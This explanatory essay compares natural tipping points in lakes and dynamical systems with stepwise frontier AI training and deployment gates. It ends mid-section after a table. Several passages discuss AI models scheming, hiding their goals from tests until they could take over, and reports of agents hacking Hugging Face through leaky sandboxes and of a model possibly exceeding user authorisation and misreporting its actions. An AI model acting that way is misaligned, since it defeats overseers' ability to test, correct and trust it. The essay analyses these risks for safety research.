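# Do human decisions over training make AI thresholds unlike natural tipping points?

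## Tipping points, training runs and capability thresholds

A tipping point is a threshold at which a small further change moves a system into a different state, often one that is hard to leave. Researchers look for tipping points in lakes, fisheries, ocean currents, financial markets and the human brain. Some people worry that artificial intelligence (AI) models could also become capable enough to pass a point where the consequences change abruptly and nobody can undo them. One hopeful reply is that people build AI models in steps and choose each step. Judging that reply requires some knowledge of how natural systems tip and how a company makes an AI model.

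### A lake that turns murky

Shallow lakes are the standard example. In *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* (2001), the ecologist Marten Scheffer describes two states such a lake can be in. In the clear state, plants cover the bottom, where they hold the sediment in place, take up nutrients and shelter zooplankton, the tiny animals that eat algae. In the murky state, algae and loose mud block the light, so plants cannot grow. Waves and foraging fish stir up the bare sediment, which makes the water darker still. The fish also eat most of the zooplankton, which have no plants to hide in, so the algae bloom unchecked.

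Each state sustains itself through feedback, a loop in which the result of a process strengthens that process. Plants grow in clear water and keep it clear. Murky water kills plants, and without them it stays murky.

Suppose that fertiliser from nearby farms washes into a clear lake, a little more each year. The amount of nutrients flowing in is the control parameter, the slowly changing condition that pushes a system towards a tipping point. For a long time the plants absorb the extra nutrients and the lake looks much the same. Eventually the load is too high and some plants die, so the remaining ones absorb less, the water darkens, and more plants die. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) describes the same pattern in many kinds of system, where feedback completes the change once the threshold is passed. Even if the farmers stopped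 adding fertiliser at that moment, the lake might still go murky.

A murky lake does not clear as soon as its phosphorus load drops back below the level that turned it murky. *Food-web stability signals critical transitions in temperate shallow lakes* shows this with a computer model of a lake that can be either clear or murky at loads between 1.3 and 3.7 milligrams per square metre per day. As the load rises, a clear lake stays clear until about 3.7. Once it has turned murky, the load has to fall to about 1.3 before the plants come back. Ecologists call this lag hysteresis. Because of it, one lake can be clear and another murky at the same load, depending on what happened to them earlier.

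A shift that is hard to reverse can still be reversible. Scheffer notes that temporarily removing part of the fish stock can often return a murky lake to a stable clear state. According to *Mowing Submerged Macrophytes in Shallow Lakes with Alternative Stable States*, a strong disturbance such as mowing the underwater plants may also turn a clear lake murky before its nutrient load reaches the upper critical value, if the load is already above the lower one.

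This is why a long quiet record below a threshold is weak evidence about what lies beyond it. Suppose the managers of the model lake measure the water for thirty years while the load rises slowly from 1.5 to 3.5. They will have thirty years of accurate reports of clear water, but none at a load of 3.8. Another decade at 3.5 would add no information about 3.8, because the range of loads the record covers matters much more than its length in years. The managers also cannot count on the water getting gradually worse as a warning. Scheffer and colleagues point out that the state of a system "may show little change" before it tips. There are sometimes subtler traces, which researchers call early-warning signals. For example, a system near its tipping point can take longer to recover from a small disturbance.

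Managers can also learn from other lakes. Scheffer and colleagues argue that where the same kind of shift happens repeatedly, people may discover the thresholds by experience. People can learn much less this way about the climate and the ocean circulation, since there is only one of each.

Real lakes fit the tipping-point model less neatly than the textbooks suggest. *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns* (Davidson, Sayer and colleagues, 2023) compares data from 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States with simulations of lakes with and without two alternative states. The real lakes matched the simulations without alternative states. In the 99 lakes with five years of measurements, nitrogen and phosphorus together explained about 71% of the variation in algae in a single year, and about 84% once the researchers averaged over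 all five. That is roughly what we would expect if algae increased gradually with nutrients, with a lot of noise from year to year. The finding does not rule out tipping points in particular lakes. But in both lakes and AI, a change that looks sudden may be noise, so we need evidence to establish whether a given system has a tipping point.

### How a developer makes a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It contains a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it responds to input. Training adjusts those numbers. A training run is one planned use of computing power to produce a new model or train an existing one further.

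In the first stage, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing and code. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the next predictions slightly better. The model learns language, facts and considerable skill this way. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks, such as fixing a faulty program, and receives a score for each attempt, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A developer can plan and launch reinforcement learning as a separate run, so a single product may come from several training runs.

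During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Each is a working model that staff can test, use, train further, or return to if something later goes wrong, so testing can begin before training ends. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, annawang (2026) suggests that developers take checkpoints throughout training and file a short digital fingerprint of each with an outside auditor. The company could then use a checkpoint internally only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The suggested wait starts at 10 days and might grow to 90.

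After some testing, a developer's employees usually start using a new model before the public does. This is called internal use, whether or not the model is later released. It can be extensive, since the people who can benefit most from a strong new model include those building the next one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) follows the same order, with different precautions at each stage. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, contains models in sealed-off computing environments during research, tests and closely monitors them during internal use, and adds protection against misuse once outsiders have access.

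After releasing a model, developers continue to train it, connect it to new tools and replace it with updated versions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) includes monitoring after release among the sources the company uses to assess risk. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must revise its safety reports if further training changes what a model can do.

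### Four decisions

People make four decisions along this path: whether to start a training run, continue it, use the model internally, and release it. The decision to start a run has to rest on earlier models and forecasts, because the new model does not exist yet. The other three decisions are gates, meaning points at which people can test the model before deciding whether to go ahead.

All four are real decisions, and in 2026 OpenAI publicly chose to wait on each of them at least once. In August the company announced, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it was holding off on starting its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It wanted to do smaller-scale training and tests first, to check its safeguards and collect more evidence that its models behave as intended.

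In the same announcement, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. It did so partly because its AI agents had acted against Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A month later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal to work towards.

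OpenAI faced a decision about internal use in July. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) recounts how a limited group of staff worked with a model trained for long tasks and saw failures that the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests and monitoring based on what it had learned, and then restored limited access. Internal use thus exposed the problem before OpenAI had tests that could catch it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before it becomes broad "rather than after".

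In September OpenAI held back a new model over concerns including whether it stayed within what a user had authorised and whether it accurately reported what it had done. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* (2026), Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision and added that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process.

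The decision at one gate need not match the decision at another. The proposal by annawang blocks internal use during the waiting period but lets training continue, partly because stopping training too would give developers a reason to test fewer checkpoints. Legislators have also started to distinguish between the gates. In the United Kingdom, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) has separate headings for controls on training and internal deployment, for safety evidence before release, and for irreversible release. The clearest example of the last is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

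### Lines in a policy and thresholds in the world

In most safety policies, whether a developer stops at a gate depends partly on a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, gives the example of an AI system that can provide clear instructions for making highly lethal and transmissible pathogens.

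Developers could set thresholds for compute or risk instead of capabilities. A compute threshold is based on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but only loosely connected to danger, since better algorithms can produce a risky model with less computing power. A risk threshold limits the estimated likelihood and size of harm, much as aviation regulators set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. But aviation regulators have data on past failures, and AI developers have very little. Capability thresholds are a compromise, and the Frontier Model Forum reports that they have become the most common kind. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found them in nine developers' policies (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that twelve companies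 have published such policies since an international summit in Seoul in 2024, and that new legislation has begun to build on them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties decisions about release and development to capability thresholds. If a model reaches the level called High, OpenAI does not release it until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model still in development reaches the level called Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, and the company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation.

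OpenAI first applied the Critical level in 2026, to a model called Astra. On August 7 it determined that Astra might have critical abilities in cybersecurity. On September 1, after more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did have them, because with the right tools and access the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. These dates record when OpenAI reached its judgements and do not imply that Astra's abilities jumped on either day, or that anything changed in the world's computer networks.

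A capability threshold is therefore different from a tipping point, though people call both "thresholds". A regulator might limit a lake's phosphorus load to 2 milligrams per square metre per day. A clear lake in the model tips at 3.7, so the limit would protect it from rising nutrients by a wide margin. The same limit would not restore a lake that has already turned murky, because the load would have to drop to 1.3. The regulator chose the limit and could change it, but that would not move the tipping points, which depend on how the plants, fish and algae interact.

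Cyberattacks could have a similar tipping point, at which attackers using AI find flaws faster than defenders can repair them and each break-in makes the next one easier. Its location would depend partly on how good the model is, but also on how quickly defenders work and how many attackers have access, which tests of the model don't measure. A capability threshold set by policy could therefore fall well short of the tipping point or well past it. The Frontier Model Forum calls capability "an indirect proxy for risk" and warns that capability thresholds alone may miss how people use a system after release.

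There might also be a tipping point in a quantity for which no policy sets a threshold. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, quoted by the Science Media Centre, reports that tests of single AI agents cannot always predict how a group will behave, and that the size of the group can change the outcome. If so, the number of agents could act as a control parameter while each agent's measured ability stays the same. Or some areas may have no tipping point, and harm may rise steadily with capability, as algae seem to increase with nutrients in the lakes that Davidson and colleagues studied. A capability threshold would then still be a sensible place to stop and check, but crossing it would not set off a sudden change.

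Nutrients often build up in a lake without anyone choosing the next level or testing it first, whereas AI developers choose when to start a training run and can test a model before they continue, use or release it. Does that difference make dangerous thresholds in AI easier to find and stop short of? And does it hold in every respect, from the size of each step to who decides whether to take the next one?

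## The argument that stepwise AI development is safer than natural drift

Optimists about AI answer yes to both questions. Their argument has five premises:

1. AI capability rises in separate steps, mostly through training runs.
2. People choose whether to take each step.
3. Developers test each new model before it has a chance to do serious harm.
4. Failures grow gradually, so people notice small ones before large ones happen.
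5. Once people notice a failure, they can stop or fix the problem before taking the next step.

If all of these premises are true, a developer approaching a dangerous threshold will see signs of it and have a chance to avoid crossing it. The argument needs every premise. People could choose every step but learn nothing because their tests are poor, or learn exactly what is wrong but carry on because a competitor is close behind.

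Most of the argument's premises are about what people and companies do. Most of the disagreement is over the premise that failures grow gradually, which is about how AI systems behave and how the world responds to them. A company can't make that premise true just by adopting a better policy.

### What a quiet record is worth

People often estimate a risk from its base rate, meaning how often the event has happened in similar cases. If it has never happened, a rough rule from Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance on the next trial at 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of trials so far. If the model lake has been clear for 30 years, the rule gives a 1/32 chance, or about 3%, that it will not stay clear next year.

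But the rule assumes that every trial carries the same risk, and the lake's risk rose with its nutrient load. Each new AI model is usually more capable than the last, so thirty frontier models without a catastrophe are also weak evidence about the thirty-first.

So the optimist needs a better kind of record, and under the premises there are two ways to get one. The first is testing. Suppose the lake's managers could wall off one bay and raise the load there to 3.8 while the rest of the lake stayed at 3.5. If the bay turned murky, they would lose it but learn to keep the load below 3.8 elsewhere. Testing AI before release could likewise give developers evidence about a level of capability that the outside world has not yet encountered.

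The second is gradual failure. If AI failures get steadily worse as models improve, people, unlike the lake's managers, can follow the trend in small failures instead of waiting for a large one.

Both depend on the test resembling the real thing. If the wall around the bay also keeps out the fish that stir up mud, the bay may stay clear at a nutrient load that would cloud the whole lake.

### Jet engines and a sequence of models

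Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, compares AI with aircraft. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from his time as chief AI scientist at Meta, he rejects the idea that someone will switch on a superintelligent system and immediately lose control of it. He argues that nobody in 1960 would have put a thousand people on the first transatlantic jet without testing it. Airliners became safe through decades of careful engineering, and he expects AI to become safe the same way. The forum post *yann lecun on agi and ai safety* quotes him calling this "a process of iterative refinement". He also says there that getting it slightly wrong may hurt some people but will not wipe out humanity.

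The editors at TIME added a note that aviation's trial and error killed thousands of passengers. LeCun's view allows for that, but the analogy also assumes that enough people survive each failure to learn from it. This is true of plane crashes, after which people can study the wreckage and improve the next plane. People disagree about whether the worst AI failures will also be small enough to learn from, and the history of aviation can't settle that.

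LeCun still held this view in 2026. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he told a meeting in Seoul in October that AI evolves gradually across many fields, so an AI with superhuman powers could not suddenly appear and rule humanity. He also said that current AI mostly reproduces knowledge people already have, except in mathematics and software development. That exception is a big one because OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the company's Critical level in cybersecurity.

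Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun calls the year's incidents, including the one in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, "totally preventable". LeCun blames leaky and badly designed sandboxes, the sealed-off environments that should have contained the agents. He may be right, but the stepwise argument holds only if developers actually prevent such failures, or at least learn enough from each one to prevent a worse one. The incidents are some evidence that developers don't always prevent even preventable failures.

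Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, makes the argument in more detail. He imagines a sequence of models, M1, M2, M3 and so on, from several companies. Each is somewhat more capable than the one before, and people trust it with longer tasks and more responsibility. No single model marks the arrival of superintelligence. Researchers therefore only have to get from handling the problems of the first n models to handling those of the next one, rather than leap from making a chatbot refuse to give drug recipes to controlling a system that could take over the world.

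If researchers are failing at alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, Barak expects the harm to grow roughly exponentially. If, for example, M1's worst failure cost $1 million and the cost tripled with each model, M14 would be the first to cause a trillion-dollar catastrophe. By then, people would have seen thirteen smaller failures, the last costing about half a trillion dollars. This is far more warning than the lake's managers get, though the last few warnings would themselves be disasters. Barak also doesn't assume that people would act on the warnings. He thinks humanity will get many chances to make AI safe and could still miss them all.

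The philosopher William MacAskill adds that people will have help from AI. He asks whether humans can align an AI a little below human level, then whether they and that AI together can align one at human level, and so on up, rather than whether humans can align a strong superintelligence on their own. This makes each step easier if the helpers are reliable. If a helper is confidently wrong, or has goals of its own, its mistakes could carry over into the model it helps to align.

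In *More Was Possible*, a magazine review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Clara Collier argues that even fairly fast progress gives us more than one chance if it is continuous. In reply to a critic, Collier clarified that she meant only that gradual progress is a reason to think we might be fine. She added that no fixed level of intelligence is enough to take over the world. An AI might outdo human experts and still fail because it needs laboratory experiments that take months, or because people respond well. If so, there could be many models between the first alarming one and the first that could take over.

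These people disagree widely about the size of the risk. LeCun told Forlini that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Barak is cautiously optimistic but thinks AI could cause an extinction-level event. MacAskill has put the chance of an AI takeover between 1% and 10%, and Collier agrees that building superintelligence carries an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone. These views are all consistent with the premises, because someone can believe that people will get several chances and still doubt that companies and governments will use them well.

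The argument also depends on having enough time between steps. Barak gives an example in which AI systems train their own successors. If the first model takes eight months to train and each successor takes half as long as the one before, the sixth takes about a week. The steps would still be separate, but people would have only days to find and fix a problem. Barak thinks this scenario is unlikely, partly because large gains in computing efficiency need new chips and data centres, which take time to build.

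### Before and After

Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that warns about superintelligent AI, and Soares is its president. They divide the future into two periods. Before, AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals. After, a superintelligence exists that would succeed if it tried to kill everyone, so it must never try. Their reply to the optimists goes roughly like this:

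1. People can safely run tests that might fail only Before, because a failed test After could kill them all.
2. An AI that can't win and an AI that can win face different choices, even if they have the same goals.
3. So good behaviour Before doesn't directly show how an AI will behave After.
4. Developers must therefore rely on a theory of how behaviour carries over, and they can't check that theory without taking the risk it is about.

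Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a co-worker named Bob. Suppose you want to know whether Bob would abuse his power if you made him dictator of your country. You could first make him pretend dictator of your town. But his neighbours would be watching, and they could beat him up or refuse him the real job, so a sensible Bob would behave well whether he was decent or just patient. Once he commands the army, he can order it to intimidate parliament, and his behaviour in town is little evidence of whether he will.

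Developing AI gradually doesn't obviously make it safer. Rob Bensinger, who also works at MIRI, compares a gradual increase in AI capability to giving a general one new soldier a day. The army grows smoothly, and at some point the general can stage a successful coup. Every observation before that point is of a general who couldn't yet succeed. This is like the walled-off bay, which has the right load but lacks something that matters in the whole lake, just as Bob and the general lack the opportunity to win.

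Collier takes this to mean that research on today's models is useless, as people often do. She argues that the "one shot" claim only makes sense if future systems are radically different from current ones. Max Harms, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, replied that current research is relevant but insufficient. He compares superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers have detected late. Everything engineers have learned about spacecraft would help to deflect it, but they would still get only one attempt. Harms says researchers could also learn something from a weaker AI that tried to take over and failed, but they would still have no experience of an AI strong enough to succeed.

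Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes get things right without a full test, as the designers of space probes have done with strong theories and well-understood tools. Developers could also try to fool an AI into believing it has a real chance to take over, then watch what it does. But they would need to know that the fake opportunity affects the AI's reasoning as a real one would, and that the result would still hold as the AI gets smarter. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think anyone understands AI systems well enough to know either.

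One could reasonably object that people constantly rely on untested generalisations. For example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. But a real chance of gaining power might give an AI a reason to act differently, whereas being moved to Australia doesn't give a machine one.

### Would small failures come first?

How much we can learn from tests run before an AI could seize power depends on how likely a badly aligned AI is to give itself away. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that current training methods produce models that would seize power if they could, and that each generation of tests would independently expose such a model half the time. After five generations of tests with no sign of such a model, the 10% falls to about 0.3%. If each generation would expose it only 5% of the time, the same results lower the figure only to about 8%. If the model would always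 wait until it could win, the figure stays at 10% however long the testing continues.

Barak's reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is, in effect, that a model with hidden aims would probably be exposed. Current models aren't perfect at anything, so it would be odd if they were perfect at hiding their intentions. A model that wants power might also have smaller goals, which it could start pursuing while running a company, for example. It would need a strange kind of patience to behave perfectly just so that a later model could take over the world. Barak extends the story of Bob by arguing that there will be many Bobs, who start as interns and become managers, then mayors, then governors of provinces. He finds it very unlikely that all of them would seem perfectly helpful until one becomes dictator of everything.

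He also points out that many copies of many models will be running at once, and that some would probably get caught. If each of 100 copies had an independent 1% chance of making a revealing mistake, the probability of at least one mistake would be about 63%. But copies of the same model may not act independently, because they have the same parameters. If one waits, the rest may well wait too.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, thinks people will probably get to study some scheming, in which an AI hides its real goals during training and testing. But he describes a situation in which that wouldn't be enough. Suppose AIs above capability level X can reliably hide their scheming, but only AIs above a much higher level, Y, can take over. Researchers can then catch and study the clumsier schemers below X, but between X and Y every model looks fine. If a training method makes a model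 near X stop misbehaving, researchers may not be able to tell whether they have fixed its goals or taught it to hide them better. Barak agrees that scheming is one of the hardest things to study but thinks research on current models can still yield useful findings, even if they are bad news.

One of Barak's critics gives an example of how a smooth trend could produce no warning. In the example, an AI's chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a day, and the AI knows this and will act once the chance reaches 23%. Its developer sees nothing wrong for 22 days. A careful developer could try to trick the AI into overestimating its chances by five points, so that it acts on day 18. That would expose its intentions earlier, but with an 18% chance that the takeover succeeds.

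The attack on Hugging Face and the failures OpenAI saw in its long-task model fit Barak's prediction that trouble will show up early. They fit Greenblatt's scenario equally well, because models below X should fail visibly there too, so they don't show who is right. The two predictions differ only when models get good at concealment. On Barak's view, a persistent problem would keep producing visible failures, while in Greenblatt's scenario the failures would stop. But they would also stop if developers had actually solved the problem, so a falling failure rate would be hard to interpret.

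Even if Barak is right about every model that can't take over, the first one that can will have an option that none of the earlier ones had. He doubts that the dividing line will be so clear, partly because it isn't obvious what counts as taking over. An AI might control a company, or a small country, long before it could control the world. But a gradual transition would still separate models that can't take over from models that can. Each model within it would carry some risk of succeeding, and humanity wouldn't get a second chance if one did. Ten models with a 2% risk each would together carry a risk of about 18%.

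Gradual progress doesn't by itself establish that failures grow gradually. A model's abilities could improve a little at a time while its willingness to use them against people stayed hidden, or changed when the opportunity arose. Barak may be right that this is unlikely, but that depends on how AI systems make decisions, which charts of their rising abilities don't measure.

### Smooth skill and sudden outcomes

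Suppose nobody is hiding anything. Even then, a steady improvement in skill can produce a rapid change in who wins. Chess is a good place to see this, because players have Elo ratings, numbers that predict results. If one player's rating is D points higher than an opponent's, that player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. When D is negative, the player is the weaker of the two.

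Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, notes that chess computers improved by about 50 Elo points a year for forty years. In 2000 a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer, and ten years later the same grandmaster would lose 90%. At 50 points a year, however, that change would take roughly fifteen years, since it requires a gain of about 760 points under the Elo formula. Fifteen years is still short compared with forty, and computers were improving at about the same rate in the years when they always lost.

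The change gets much sharper if the outcome depends on many games. The table below compares one game with a match of 101 games, ignoring draws and treating each game as independent.

| Computer's rating minus grandmaster's | Chance of winning one game | Chance of winning the match |
|---|---|---|
| −400 | 9% | under 0.1% |
| −200 | 24% | under 0.1% |
| −100 | 36% | 0.2% |
| −50 | 43% | 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
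| +50 | 57% | 93% |
| +100 | 64% | 99.8% |
| +200 | 76% | over 99.9% |

At 50 points a year, the computer goes from 50 points below the grandmaster to 50 above in two years. Its chance of winning a single game rises only from 43% to 57%, but its chance of winning the match rises from 7% to 93%. Someone who followed only the match results would see the grandmaster win easily for years and then suddenly start losing.

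The rules of the contest also affect where the change happens. A player rated 800 points below an opponent has about a 1% chance of winning each game, but about a 63% chance of winning at least one game out of 100. Cyberattacks can be like this, because an attacker may need to get in only once. In that case, an AI could become dangerous long before it was a match for its opponents in a typical encounter.

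Chess shows that the steady progress LeCun and Collier describe doesn't guarantee a steady change in consequences. It doesn't have a tipping point like a lake's, though, because there is no feedback. If programmers had stopped improving the computers at −50, the computers would have gone on losing most matches. A nuclear chain reaction is closer to the lake, since it grows by itself once each fission causes more than one further fission on average.

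Anyone with the ratings and the formula could have worked out years in advance roughly when the computers would start to win matches, which is a good reason to measure skill directly instead of waiting for bad outcomes. But there is no equally reliable formula for turning an AI's test scores into the chance that attackers beat defenders, or that an AI outwits the people supervising it. The developer also has to test at the right moments. If each training run adds 25 points, the developer can examine three models between −50 and +50. If each run adds 100, the developer may go straight from a model that almost always loses the match to one that almost always wins it.

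## What control over each step can and cannot prevent

People who choose each step can stop and measure, take a smaller step next time, or go back. Tipping theory, the mathematics of how systems change state abruptly, describes fairly precisely how much each of these helps. It also shows that a system can tip before its control parameter reaches a critical level, so a lake manager who knows that level exactly may still fail to keep the lake from tipping.

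### Three kinds of tipping

Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, distinguish tipping by bifurcation, by noise and by rate of change.

A bifurcation is a point at which the set of states a system can rest in changes. A clear lake in the model tips by bifurcation when its load passes 3.7, because the clear state doesn't exist above that load. Tipping by noise happens when random disturbances knock a system out of a state that is still stable. For example, a storm that tore up most of the plants might turn a lake murky at a load of 3. Tipping by rate happens when conditions change too fast for the system to stay near a stable state, even though one exists the whole time. Plants might survive if the water gets a metre deeper over ten years, but die from lack of light if the same change happens in one spring.

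The standard model of tipping by bifurcation is a single equation:

dx/dt = −(x² + μ)

Here x is the state of the system, μ is the control parameter, and dx/dt is how fast x changes. When μ is negative, x can rest at two points. The upper one, √(−μ), is stable, so x returns there after a small push. The lower one, −√(−μ), is unstable. If x falls below it, x keeps falling, which represents tipping. As μ rises to 0, the two points move closer until they meet. When μ is above 0, x has no resting point and falls wherever it starts.

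After a small push, x returns to the stable point at a rate of 2√(−μ), which falls to zero as μ rises to 0. Researchers call this critical slowing down. It makes random fluctuations larger because the system is still recovering from one disturbance when the next arrives. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) gives the formula for the variance, a measure of how widely x fluctuates. The table scales the variance to equal 1 at μ = −1.

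| μ | Recovery rate | Time for a small disturbance to halve | Distance from the stable point to the edge | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 0.35 | 2 | 1 |
| −0.25 | 1 | 0.69 | 1 | 2 |
| −0.04 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 5 |
| −0.01 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 10 |

The slower recovery and larger fluctuations are the early-warning signals that ecologists and climate scientists look for. The table also shows that noise becomes more dangerous near a threshold, because the fluctuations grow while the edge gets closer. A system can therefore easily tip before μ reaches 0.

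### Holding still to measure

Someone who controls μ can stop at −0.25, let the system settle, disturb it slightly and time its recovery. In this model the square of the recovery rate falls in a straight line as μ rises, from 4 at μ = −1 to 1 at μ = −0.25. A line through those two points reaches zero at the threshold, μ = 0. Two careful measurements are therefore enough to locate the threshold from a safe distance, which is far more than the lake's managers learned from thirty years of clear water.

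Observers get much less useful warning when conditions drift quickly. According to *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues, 2025), a useful warning requires conditions to change much more slowly than the system responds, and the noise to be small. Observers also need a reliable estimate of the system's stability and a trend that will continue long enough to extrapolate. Keeping conditions fixed meets the first requirement and gives people time to improve the stability estimate.

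*Predicting tipping points* (Lohmann, 2026) shows what happens without the pause. It simulates the same equation with added noise while μ rises steadily from −1 to 1 over 15 units of time. The variance rises sharply only long after μ has passed 0. As the table shows, a disturbance at μ = −0.04 takes 1.7 time units to halve, but in this simulation μ goes from −0.04 to 0 in 0.3 units. The system crosses the threshold before anyone could see that its recovery had slowed. Lohmann measured the variance across 10,000 simulated runs, whereas an observer in the real world has one record and would see an even weaker signal.

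Holding still also has limits, one of which is that people may measure the wrong thing. In the table, the variance of x rises fivefold between μ = −1 and μ = −0.04. But suppose 90% of the variance in an instrument's readings at the start comes from an unrelated source whose variance stays constant. The variance of the readings then rises by only 40%, which is easy to dismiss. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen find that people who ignore this kind of mixing will think the threshold is further away than it is. They conclude that the absence of a warning doesn't rule out tipping.

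The straight-line method also works only if the system obeys the right equation. It assumes that the square of the recovery rate falls in a straight line, but Lohmann gives examples, including a simple model of the Atlantic Ocean's circulation, in which the recovery rate itself does. And slower recovery doesn't show whether a collapse or a minor rearrangement will follow. Finding out takes a detailed model of the system. Lohmann calls this a catch-22, because people turned to early-warning signals hoping to do without such a model.

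Finally, waiting near a threshold gives noise more time to tip the system. If storms have a 1% chance of tipping the lake each month, pausing for a year to collect data carries a risk of about 11%. It is better to pause early, while the threshold is still far away.

Unlike conditions in a lake, an AI model's parameters don't change while staff test the model, and staff can repeat a test thousands of times. Developers can also hold back the next model, as OpenAI did in August.

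But a tipping point in cyberattacks would also depend on attackers and defenders, and most of them can't respond to a model until it is released. A developer can study the model itself during a pause before release, but seeing how the rest of the world has adjusted to it requires a pause between that release and the next.

### Choosing how far to go

When people don't know where a threshold is, the size of each step limits how far they can overshoot it, provided they check after every step and the check detects a crossing. If a control parameter drifts up by 0.4 a month and people take five months to notice that it has crossed the threshold, it will be 2 units past. If they instead raise it in steps of 0.8 and check after each one, it will be at most 0.8 past.

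Large steps have a cost of their own, because a sudden jump can tip a system even if the place it jumps to is safe. Lohmann uses a version of the equation in which the resting points shift as μ changes:

dx/dt = −(x − 2.5μ)² − μ

The stable state still disappears at μ = 0. The next table gives the positions of the stable state and the edge for four values of μ.

| μ | Edge | Stable state |
|---|---|---|
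| −1 | −3.5 | −1.5 |
| −0.5 | −1.96 | −0.54 |
| −0.2 | −0.95 | −0.05 |
| −0.04 | −0.3 | 0.1 |

Suppose the system is resting at −1.5 and someone raises μ from −1 to −0.04 in one jump. There is now a stable state at 0.1, but the edge is at −0.3. The system is below the edge, so it tips, even though μ never reached 0. If the person instead stops at μ = −0.5 and μ = −0.2 and lets the system settle each time, it reaches the stable state at 0.1, because after each increase the system is still above the new edge.

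*Parameter shifts for nonautonomous systems in low dimension* (2015) turns this into a general test. A path is "forward basin-stable" if, at every point along it, a system starting from any earlier stable state would settle into the current one. *On Conditions for Rate-induced Tipping in Multi-Dimensional Dynamical Systems* (2018) restates the main result that a system with one variable can't tip because of the speed of change along such a path. The version with moving resting points fails this test, but the simpler equation passes as long as μ rises but stays below 0, so no speed of increase can make it tip in that range.

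Applying the test to AI means asking whether a society that has adjusted to one model could cope with the next one if it arrived tomorrow. A hospital whose software defences can handle this year's attacks might cope with a slightly better attacker but collapse under a much better one. We can measure how much AI ability has jumped, but how large a jump the hospital can withstand depends on the hospital.

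### A toy example of pace

The gaps between separate steps make them safer than smooth drift only in some cases. A toy example with illustrative numbers shows which ones.

In the simplest model of tipping by rate in Ashwin and Wieczorek's paper, the stable state moves and the system follows it at a fixed recovery rate. The system tips if it ever falls behind by more than a set distance. When the stable state moves smoothly, the lag settles at that state's speed divided by the recovery rate.

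Suppose the system recovers at a rate of 0.5 per month and tips if it lags by more than 1. A smooth drift of 0.4 per month gives a lag of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so the system does not tip.

Suppose the stable state moves the same distance in jumps of 0.8 every two months. The first jump leaves the system 0.8 behind. Over the next two months, that lag shrinks to e^(−1), or about 37%, of its size, which is 0.29. The second jump raises the lag to 1.09, and the system tips. If the system didn't tip, the lag after each jump would rise towards 0.8/(1 − e^(−1)), or about 1.27.

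With six months between jumps, the lag from earlier jumps almost disappears before the next one, and the peak is only 0.8/(1 − e^(−3)), or about 0.84. The table also includes two schedules with smaller jumps.

| Schedule | Average pace per month | Peak lag | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth drift | 0.4 | 0.80 | Safe |
| 0.2 every half month | 0.4 | 0.90 | Safe |
| 0.4 every month | 0.4 | 1.02 | Tips |
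| 0.8 every two months | 0.4 | 1.27 | Tips |
| 0.8 every six months | 0.13 | 0.84 | Safe |

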